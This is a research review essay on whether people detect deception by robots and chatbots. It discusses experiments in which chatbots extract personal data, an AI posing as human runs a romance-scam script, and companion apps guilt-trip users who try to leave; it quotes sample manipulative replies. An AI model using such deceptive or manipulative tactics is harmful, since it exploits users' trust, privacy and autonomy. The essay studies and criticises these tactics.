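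The best evidence for vigilance comes from studies of how people judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with a total of 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so they erred towards scepticism.

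This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe anything. But the experiments asked people to judge accuracy, and in Levine's theory that question is itself a trigger for suspicion. People could be good at judging claims and still seldom think to do it. In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, the reviewer takes a similar middle position, agreeing that others have exaggerated human gullibility but doubting that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

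Even if people are vigilant towards each other, their vigilance may not work as well on machines. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance towards a claim from vigilance towards its source. Comparing a claim with what one already knows should work equally well whether it comes from a neighbour or a chatbot. Judging the source is different, because people have to decide whether it is competent and benevolent, often from slight signs. Willis and Todorov found that people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as others did with unlimited time (a correlation of 0.73).

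By the age of three, children seem to prefer informants who are kind and competent. People acquired this habit of judging sources among other people, whose kindness usually takes some time or effort. Vigilance should therefore work best on a chatbot when the user already knows something about the subject, and worst when she has to judge whether it serves her interests.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, tested part of this. They showed 405 people in Poland two true health claims and two false ones, including one in favour of urine therapy. Each participant saw all four claims as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

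| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

People rated true claims as more credible than false ones in every format, but the difference was only about half as large for ChatGPT as for articles. Frequent chatbot use didn't seem to help, since frequent users rated the false claims about as credible as other people did.

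The forum posts made the false claims seem even more credible, so the cause may be the conversational format rather than anything special about machines. It's hard to be sure, because the forum page also showed a username that suggested health expertise, which is itself a sign of trustworthiness that is easy to fake. The participants were mostly women, many of them students, and they judged only four claims.

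The researchers also asked everyone to rate credibility, so people who consult a chatbot at home, without that prompt, may be less careful. The participants only judged health facts from screenshots. They didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT was acting in their interest, and it never asked them for money or a password.

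## Experiments in which robots and chatbots exploited trust

In several experiments, robots and chatbots have asked people to share personal details, make a risky bet, help break a rule, or open a door. Security specialists call such attempts social engineering, which means using psychology to get people to give up information, money or access.

Researchers can't cause participants serious losses, so each experiment uses a harmless substitute. People bet a few euros, install a safe app or shred papers that nobody needs. As in the fake fire experiment, some may have gone along because they correctly assumed they were safe.

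### Information

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) ran the original treasure hunt, with an iCub that worked properly. They based it on the former hacker Kevin Mitnick's model of fraud, in which a fraudster learns about someone, builds trust and then uses that trust to get something.

iCub began by chatting with each of the 61 players for three to five minutes, while an experimenter controlled the timing of its lines. It asked for their date of birth, the names of their boss, siblings and pet, their Facebook username and similar details. Most of the questions came from research on identity theft and on the security questions that websites use to reset passwords. About 92% of the players answered everything, and three declined a few questions. According to Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and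 Social Engineering*, even the players who had scored lowest on an earlier test of susceptibility to social engineering answered every question.

The players didn't find the questions intrusive (2.4 on a scale up to 7). They had some reason to feel safe, because each had signed a consent form in which the researchers promised to keep their data confidential. Aroyo replies that real social engineers also approach people where they feel safe, such as at home or in the office. That is true, but these players were right to feel safe, unlike people being questioned by a fraudster.

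The study also had no human interviewer for comparison, and players said they would have given a person much the same answers. The experiment therefore shows that people will tell a friendly robot these things, but not that they will tell it more than they would a friendly human interviewer.

Five players said they had been more open because a machine has no ulterior motives, but the people who control a machine may have some. In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues explored what might happen if an attacker took over a social robot. The study had around 50 participants, according to Global Security Mag's *Social exposure*. In the part of the study about information, the researchers got sensitive personal details from all but one participant, at a rate of about one detail a minute, according to the technology news site Verdict.

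The best evidence on getting people to disclose personal information comes from chatbots. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot and could talk about whatever they liked. Software counted the personal details in each conversation. The researchers also checked some of those details against the participants' profiles on the recruitment site and confirmed that 40 people had given false ones.

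| Chatbot | Instructions | Personal details collected | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chat with the user | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal information | Most | 16 |
| Helpful | Help first, then ask | About as many as the direct one | 17 |
| Sympathetic | Help, offer empathy and reassurance, then ask | Fewer than the direct one, more than the ordinary one | 4 |

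The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details, so its low total mostly shows that people don't volunteer much unless asked. The other three asked about equally often, so they are more useful to compare. People expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot, 19% of those with the helpful one, and none of those with the sympathetic one. They also thought the sympathetic chatbot posed less risk to their privacy than the other two did.

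Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic strategy the most effective, although it collected less personal information than the other two. Which strategy is most effective depends on how the information will be used. A thief who needs one person's real date of birth would prefer the sympathetic chatbot, because a false date is useless to him. Someone who wants as much information as possible, even if some of it is false, might prefer the direct one.

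People trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, even though only the sympathetic one was built to collect their details. Their trust was therefore poorly calibrated. A few people were suspicious, including one who asked the sympathetic chatbot why it wanted the information when it was just an AI. In contrast, some iCub players had reasoned that the robot had no ulterior motive because it was just a machine.

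More than 90% of people who talked to one of the three prying chatbots gave some personal details, compared with only 24% of those asked for them on a web form in return for a more personalised chat. A form shows all its questions at once, while a chatbot can ask for one small detail at a time, and people may feel rude leaving a question unanswered in conversation.

These results come from a single session with people who knew they were in a study. The software counted a hobby the same as a health condition, and the details people gave most often were their age, hobbies and country. But many participants gave the chatbot false details even though the recruitment site already held the true ones, so they didn't all treat the conversation as a safe exercise. The models were weak by current standards. The largest of the three collected the most details, and people didn't feel that their privacy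 was at greater risk with it, so a newer model might collect even more.

### Compliance

After the chat, the players began the egg hunt, in which iCub's hints were always correct. As the game went on, players who had failed to find an egg became more likely to go back to the robot for another hint instead of searching by themselves. Twenty-four players ran out of time. The robot then invited the other 37 to stake their €7.50 on finding a sixth egg, for double or nothing. It recommended that they try, and all 37 accepted.

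Only 16 of the 37 who bet found the sixth egg, so the average bet was worth about €6.50 (16/37 × €15), a euro less than the prize they already had. But the players couldn't have known these odds, and they had just found five eggs in a row with the robot's help, so it wasn't foolish of them to expect to find a sixth.

Afterwards, 62% of the 37 players said iCub had influenced their decision, another 8% said it had in some way, and 24% said it hadn't. But its advice may have mattered less than players said. The robot gave its recommendation in its last sentence, and on average players accepted the bet about a second before it finished speaking. Its words also appeared on a screen, so some players may have read ahead, but others may have decided before they reached the advice. Several said they were simply happy to keep playing.

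All 15 players who won with the faulty iCub also took the bet, bringing the total to 52 out of 52 across the two experiments. Because everyone accepted, whether the robot ran smoothly or malfunctioned, researchers can't tell how much trust contributed. To find out, they would need a larger stake that some people refused, or a group that received the same offer from a plain screen.

The players' trust in the robot's benevolence rose in every group, including those who ran out of time and those who lost the bet. The losers also came to like iCub more and to rate its ability more highly. Aroyo and colleagues suggest that players, who on average guessed the childlike robot's age at about 11 or 12, empathized with it as if it might be upset about losing too. That is possible, but each group had no more than 24 people, and iCub really had been helpful throughout. Players filled in the second questionnaire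 after the bet, so the rise in trust can't show that trust led them to gamble.

In the second experiment in Aroyo's thesis, people did what a robot asked while losing trust in its integrity. The experiment, in Japan, used an android that looked exactly like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese roboticist. Participants first learned about Ishiguro's achievements. They then sat alone with the android, supposedly to judge how well it could teach, while a hidden experimenter chose what it said. The analysis covers 16 people.

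The android made 14 requests. It first asked people to take a seat and pour water, then to do 30 push-ups and take a selfie in a room where signs banned photographs. Later it asked them to go behind a curtain that the experimenter had told them to stay away from, delete recordings from a computer there, shred a folder of confidential papers and keep all of this secret. If someone refused, it asked up to two more times. A person scored a full point for obeying at once, less for obeying after a repeated request and nothing for refusing.

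The group as a whole considered seven of the requests socially inappropriate. The average obedience score was 75% for those seven and 90% for the rest. When the analysis instead used each person's own opinion, the scores were 82% and 89%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Aroyo concludes that people obeyed requests they disapproved of as much as other requests. This conclusion is too strong, because a study this small could easily miss a real difference of seven points.

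Participants also rated the requests only after the experimenter had revealed the study's true purpose. Some may have decided only then that shredding the papers was wrong. Still, several said they had begun to have doubts when the android sent them behind the curtain, but went anyway.

Participants' ratings of the android's integrity fell from 27.3 to 22.7, while their ratings of its ability and benevolence stayed about the same. They also felt closer to it than before, and nine of the 16 kept its secret when the experimenter interviewed them. Some wanted to help it. A few said they could blame the robot if anything went wrong, which fits Ullrich and colleagues' suggestion that people hand responsibility to a robot partly to share the blame. As in the experiment with the faulty robot and the orange juice, compliance alone is weak evidence of trust.

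It is also unclear whether Ishiguro's authority affected how participants responded, because nobody received the same requests from an ordinary robot. The participants also had authority of their own, since they were there to evaluate the android. To isolate the effect of authority, a study would need neutral conditions like those in *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), in which each of 120 people completes 12 tasks with a chatbot. The chatbot gives neutral answers in some tasks and manipulative ones in others, including answers it presents as guidance from experts or officials.

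The thesis reports that participants who were more neurotic or scored as more susceptible to social engineering obeyed more. Among the iCub players, susceptibility scores did not predict who answered the questions. With 16 people and about a dozen possible correlations, it would not be surprising for one or two to appear by chance, so these findings are a poor basis for deciding who needs protection.

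In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues gave trust more time to develop. They told volunteers from a university community to expect a week of texting with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained member of the university's staff. The other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and it denied being an AI when asked. Both partners followed a platonic version of the agenda that romance scammers use. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

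Participants trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if they trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, but that difference was not statistically significant.

About 46% installed the app that the AI recommended, and 18% installed the human's. The 46% is less impressive than it looks because only 22 of the 32 people who began the main experiment finished it, so the percentages appear to mean ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues report no statistical test of this gap, and the result of one would depend on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the other six installed only the AI's, and chance would produce a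 split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four installed only the human's app, the split would be seven to one, and the probability would rise to 7%.

The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, each with a different pretext, and some people may have had more use for the tool. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have been an easy way to control for this.

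The human partners had six hours of training and took part as one of their normal work duties, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and some praised it as a good listener. The AI's advantage may therefore have come from greater attentiveness rather than special skill at persuasion.

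The experiment shows that an AI can successfully mimic a human, but not that people trust AI more than they trust each other, because the participants thought both partners were human. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which let people reinterpret oddities they had explained away.

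Levine's truth-default theory suggests a slightly different reading, in which the clues were there all week but most participants had no reason to look for them until somebody told them that one partner was artificial. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than telling whether a single stranger is real. A few participants were suspicious during the week, and one of them asked the partner directly and believed the denial.

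### Access

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a wheeled robot outside a locked student residence at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Residents had a practical reason to be careful about whom they let in. Unlike most of the participants described above, the passers-by met the robot outside a laboratory.

| Situation | Times people helped | Share |
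|---|---|---|
| Robot asked one person to let it in | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| Robot asked one person to let it out | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Robot asked a group to let it in | 10 of 14 | 71% |

The difference between letting the robot in and letting it out was not statistically significant. Groups were much more likely than individuals to let it in, perhaps partly because a group has more people who might open the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of helping, a group of three would let the robot in 46% of the time, and it would take six people to reach 71%. In smaller groups, people must also have influenced each other, perhaps by making the robot seem less threatening or more amusing. But the 19% comes from only 16 people, and the true figure could plausibly be twice as high.

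When the robot posed as a food delivery machine, people let it in 76% of the time. Looking like a delivery robot is a trust cue that takes almost no effort to fake. According to Harvard's engineering school, only one person considered whether the robot was authorised to enter.

Booth and colleagues define overtrust as the unfounded belief that a robot does not intend to deceive and carries no risk. Some of their results don't fit this definition well. Only 15 individuals and groups said they had thought the robot might be a bomb, but 87% of them helped it anyway. Someone who thinks a robot might be a bomb believes it carries some risk, unless she immediately dismisses the thought. Some may have opened the door because refusing felt awkward, or because a bomb seemed too unlikely to worry about.

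The percentages would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same students held the door for a human stranger carrying a pizza. If they did so just as often, the problem would be the door policy more than trust in robots. A robot would still add a new danger, because the person who sent it could be far away and unlikely to be caught.

### From experiments to real scams

Much larger experiments have measured whether AI can change people's opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. Three of the studies it lists also measured how well humans did on the same task. The changes are in percentage points.

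| Topic | Participants | Change produced by AI | Change produced by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, in conversation | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Policy issues, in written text | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Political propaganda, in written text | 8,221 | 21 | 23 |

AI had a clear lead only on the trivia questions, the only one of the three tasks that involved a conversation. That fits the results from chatbots that ask for personal details, but people are easy to persuade about trivia because few care whether their answer is right. In another study in the report, participants' belief in conspiracy theories fell by 16.5 points after three rounds of conversation with an AI, and the effect was still there two months later. The change was arguably good for them, and it shows that a chatbot can also change beliefs that matter to people.

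In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they split the money.

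This result is evidence against the idea that people will do anything a chatbot they like asks. It is weaker evidence against the experiments on exploitation, because the researchers told everyone truthfully who or what they were talking to and that the study involved no deception. Participants also had only a conversation with their adviser rather than a week of friendship, and many people may already have firm views about giving to charity.

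Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A control group made the same decisions using information cards instead of a chatbot, which shows how much the conversation itself adds. This design would have helped in several of the smaller studies.

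Bengio and colleagues found many documented real-world cases of people using AI to influence others, but little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or works better in practice than manipulation by humans. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or fact-checkers flag as misleading is AI-generated. In one of the few measured effects, consumers' complaints were an estimated 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation when AI had written them.

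The report gives several reasons why manipulation might be harder in ordinary life. Reaching people often costs more than writing the message. People also have more to lose from a mistaken belief than they do in a laboratory, and they hear competing views. These are good reasons to doubt that AI propaganda will persuade whole populations, but they apply less to private conversations. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening already gives it her attention, and she may not mention its advice to anyone who would object. Fraud victims are also often too embarrassed to report it, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

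The most direct evidence about real fraud comes from interviews with people who carry it out. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams run out of guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and most of those were victims of human trafficking. These workers befriended strangers online over weeks or months, then senior staff took over and persuaded them to put money into fake investments.

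In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. Gressel and colleagues treat this as the share of the work that AI could take over. Other operations may differ, but the interviews as a whole support the same split of work.

All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies, which they then copied into the conversation. This is strong evidence that these scam operations use AI, although the researchers couldn't draw a random sample and found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts. Nobody has compared victims' losses with and without AI, so it is unclear whether AI makes the scams more successful.

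A chatbot's provider may struggle to notice that it is being used for romance scams, because most of the conversation looks like ordinary kindness. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance scam conversations through three widely available content filters. The conversations covered only the stages before any request for money. The filters flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason. For example, one filter treated an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

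No insider reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle they mentioned was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. The con artist in the earlier example valued his time at $15 an hour, far more than a captive worker costs the people holding him. Gressel and colleagues expect AI to get cheaper and police raids to make the compounds more expensive to run, so they predict that software will gradually take over the friendly conversation. They think people will still handle the last stage, when the victim hands over the money, because insiders considered it too important to leave to a machine.

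## When building trust becomes manipulation

Romance scammers are kind to people to rob them, so their kindness is plainly wrong. Companion apps are harder to judge. Companies sell these chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many customers get the warm conversation they wanted. But the companies also earn more if customers find it hard to leave.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

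Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did. Software can detect these goodbyes, which come just before the company loses the user's attention.

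The researchers then audited six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with an app and then saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something or ignored the goodbye.

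The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 43%, which doesn't match these counts. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, puts the share at over one-third.)

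If that average held whenever people say goodbye, a manipulative farewell would appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations and in roughly one in five of the longest, so the most devoted users would see the most of them. This is only a rough estimate, because the data on how often people say goodbye came from other chatbots.

The audit also has a weakness that makes it harder to assign blame. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI. A jealous vampire character, for example, might refuse to let someone leave because a user wrote him that way.

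To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

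| Jessie's reply | Example | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
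| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The paper's headline 14-fold increase is in the number of messages people sent, and it is so large mainly because they sent almost none after the ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply kept them about 80 seconds longer.

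In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint made participants more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy continuing more, so enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship. Some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because the conversations had been so short.

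The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite. One participant offered to come back after 8 pm when Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm. Another was less polite and told Jessie it was about to stop existing.

The comparison is a little unfair because an ordinary goodbye ends a conversation, whereas "one more thing" invites the question "what is it?" A friend who says it at the door will also delay people. A better control would have been a reply that offered something useful and then delivered it. The participants were leaving because the researchers had told them to, so the experiment also doesn't show whether Jessie could have delayed someone with a train to catch.

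### Why a company might allow it

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which tend to grow when people use the app for longer. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as to profit.

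This fits the idea that the business model encourages clinging, but a single app is weak evidence. The three apps with advertisements also ranged from 13.5% to 59%, so something else must matter too.

Companies have a reason to avoid the cruder tactics. Restraint and neediness made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. Restraint also raised their rating of how much the company deserved a lawsuit, from 17 to 37 out of 100. After the experiment with Jessie, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy, and some compared it to abusive former partners.

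The hint kept people the longest. They rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more likely to quit, complain or blame the company. If companies respond only to complaints and lost customers, they will keep using hints even after they stop using threats.

It is unclear whether anyone designed these messages. De Freitas and colleagues list several possible sources, including developers' instructions and side effects of training. A company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations could make it clingy without intending to, much as training on users' approval can produce sycophancy.

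### When a confidence changes hands

A person who confides in a companion app also has to trust whoever later holds the records. Character.AI's users talk to its characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and sought to sell its users' data along with the business.

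The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's auction of users' chats. Maryland's attorney general said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The officials also said that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chats of 2.1 million minors were up for auction and that the only disclosed bidder had existed for only a day when it was chosen. The officials said some of those chats were sexually explicit (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*).

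In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said that user data would move with the service but that the accounts and data of people under 18 would not.

A sale doesn't have to harm users. The buyer might keep the same privacy rules, and some people would rather have their chats change owners than lose a companion that remembers them. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023, users reported something like grief. But a human friend who goes bankrupt doesn't have to offer your secrets to creditors. Someone who decided that a Character.AI character was kind, or even that the company was honest, couldn't judge a buyer that might not exist yet.

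### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and their accounts differ on whether the farewell messages qualify. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

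The hint fits this account well. The user can read it but can't tell whether the app has more information for her or its owner just benefits if she stays. De Freitas's later work also suggests that secrecy matters. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity did less to keep people in the conversation when they perceived an intention to manipulate them.

The chatbot's "No, you're not going" fits poorly with the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because the pressure is obvious. Yet it kept people from leaving for about a minute. Susser and colleagues could call this coercion rather than manipulation, although a chatbot can't physically restrain anyone. They could also say that the commercial purpose was still hidden.

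On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, manipulators try to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulators' own standards, such as guilt about something that isn't wrong. This doesn't require secrecy, so a guilt trip can be manipulative even when the victim recognises it. "I exist solely for you" looks like an attempt to make someone feel guilty about abandoning a program that, on most views, can't feel abandoned. It seems to have failed in the experiment, but it would still count as attempted manipulation.

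Noggle's account is harder to apply to the hint, since curiosity is not faulty if the chatbot has something interesting to add. The account also depends on what the manipulator considers appropriate. A chatbot may have no view on that, and the company's staff may never have seen the message.

Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of carelessness. Someone manipulates you if they want you to do something and don't care whether their method helps you see good reasons to do it. Suppose a company tests many replies and keeps whichever makes people stay longest, without asking whether they have any reason to stay. On Klenk's account, the company is manipulating them, whether the reply it keeps is a hint, a plea or a joke.

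This account seems the most useful of the three for companion apps, because it doesn't require the software to intend anything. It may also be too broad, since it could cover advertising jingles and television cliffhangers. Applying it also requires knowing how a company chose its chatbot's behaviour, which an outside audit can't reveal. It would be easier to call a company careless if it read the results of this audit and changed nothing.

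The accounts also differ over what harm manipulation does. Susser and colleagues argue that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The participants who kept saying they were leaving are an awkward case for both sides, because they hadn't changed their minds about leaving but were still typing.

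### Would the trust survive if each side knew?

Baier offers a test that doesn't require defining manipulation. Her example is an old-fashioned marriage in which a husband trusts his wife to raise their children. If he keeps her dutiful by controlling the money, or she keeps his trust by hiding what she does, something is wrong with the relationship, even if it lasts.

More generally, she asks what each side relies on in the other, and whether that quality would weaken if the other person learned it was being relied on. Love, a shared concern and professional pride usually survive the discovery and may even grow stronger, while fear, ignorance and gullibility usually don't survive it. Trust is morally bad to the extent that it depends on qualities that such a discovery would weaken.

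Suppose a user stays on a companion app because she enjoys the conversation. She can enjoy it just as much after learning that the company relies on her enjoyment. But if she stays because she thinks leaving would be rude, she will probably feel less obliged once she learns that the company relies on her politeness. The finding that perceived manipulation dampens curiosity suggests that a hint meant to make her curious would also be less effective once she knew its purpose.

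The test also applies to what the user relies on. She expects the company to protect her chats, and knowing this need not make the company less willing to do so. But if a company counted on its users never asking what would happen to their chats in a bankruptcy, it would be relying on their ignorance.

Baier calls the test tentative and doesn't claim it is the only one. She accepts that the police have to rely partly on people's fear, and that national security officers rely on the public not knowing what they know. She also assumes that people normally resent exploitation, and admits that if they don't, "horrendous forms of trust" might pass the test.

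The test has a further gap for companion apps. Someone who learns that a company profits from her loneliness is still lonely, so the company could tell her openly and keep her as a customer. The relationship might then pass the test even though it takes advantage of her. Baier mentions other states that exposure doesn't always weaken, including good nature and sexual bondage, and loneliness seems to belong with them.

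### Do simulated feelings deceive people?

Some critics object to companion robots and chatbots even when they let people leave politely, because they believe a machine deceives people whenever it seems to care. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher thinks this objection mixes up different kinds of robot deception, and he distinguishes three.

| Kind | What the robot misleads people about | Example |
|---|---|---|
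| External state deception | Something in the outside world | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment |
| Superficial state deception | A feeling or ability that it lacks | A robot looks sad but feels nothing |
| Hidden state deception | An ability or state that it conceals | A robot looks away while a hidden camera records |

Danaher judges external deception by the same rules as human lying. More controversially, he argues that superficial deception is usually not deception. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so his partner can judge his love only by how he behaves. If a robot consistently behaved as though it cared about someone, that person would be just as entitled to treat its care as genuine.

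Danaher answers the objection that people have brains and robots don't by pointing to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave more or less like anyone else. Nobody dismisses their feelings as fake. He claims that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings, not that feelings are nothing more than behaviour. The evidence also has to be rich and consistent. For example, a robot that describes your coat can probably see, but painted eyes would not show that it can.

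The argument is weaker for chatbots than for the robots Danaher had in mind. Developers train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, including many declarations of love. A chatbot would therefore produce convincing declarations whether or not it felt anything, so they are no better as evidence than the car dealer's suit.

Even if one accepts Danaher's argument, it doesn't excuse the needy farewells. He says that a robot that shows affection but sometimes acts against a person's interests may be a false friend. A companion that says it loves someone and then tries to make them feel guilty for going to bed may fit that description.

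Danaher is much harsher about hidden state deception, which he regards as betrayal when a robot has become part of someone's life. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend shouldn't be able to avoid those duties by pointing out that it is only a robot. It is therefore worse for a companion robot to record someone secretly than for a coffee machine to do so.

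He also suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. The user of a companion app is in a similar position, except that she knows a company is behind the messages and may not know what it wants.

Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, doubts that Danaher can separate superficial from hidden deception. A robot that fakes empathy also conceals its lack of empathy. One that holds its chin as if pondering a question conceals that it could have answered at once. Danaher could reply that lacking a feeling is different from hiding an ability, and that the two kinds of deception have different consequences. Someone who wrongly thinks a robot can see her will be careful, while someone who wrongly thinks it can't will let her guard down.

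That reply works for cameras but not for feelings, because a user who wrongly believes that a companion cares about her also lets her guard down. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that people may trust robots in general too much because they overestimate what robots can do.

Robert and Linda Sparrow take the strictest view, in their work on robots that care for older people. As Berzuk and colleagues summarise their argument, people want somebody to care about them, and a robot can't. A robot can therefore satisfy this desire only by deceiving them, and people have a moral duty to see the world accurately.

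The duty is the weakest part of the argument. It seems harsh to say that a woman with advanced dementia is failing in a duty when a robot animal comforts her. Comfort also does not always depend on a false belief, since people cry at films without thinking the characters are real.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot can deceive without anyone intending it, because deception depends on what the deceived person comes to believe. They think such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, so critics of a comforting robot would have to show that it does some harm. The Sharkeys themselves have suggested one possible harm, a loss of dignity when older people treat robot babies or pets as though they were alive.

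### Useful illusions and what they might cost

Other writers think some robot deception is harmless or even good. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions machines create with stage magic, and Sætra reads him as arguing that deception is neutral or even positive. The comparison suits an adult who knows her companion is software and enjoys the performance, but it doesn't suit the farewell messages, because magicians don't normally try to stop their audience from leaving.

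The roboticist Ronald Arkin mentions two cases in which deception might help the person deceived. A rescue robot could calm someone who is panicking, and a care robot could help manage a patient with dementia. In Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), he says that people need to discuss such deception, not that it is justified. His working definition of deception, a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, doesn't fit either case well, since the person deceived is supposed to benefit.

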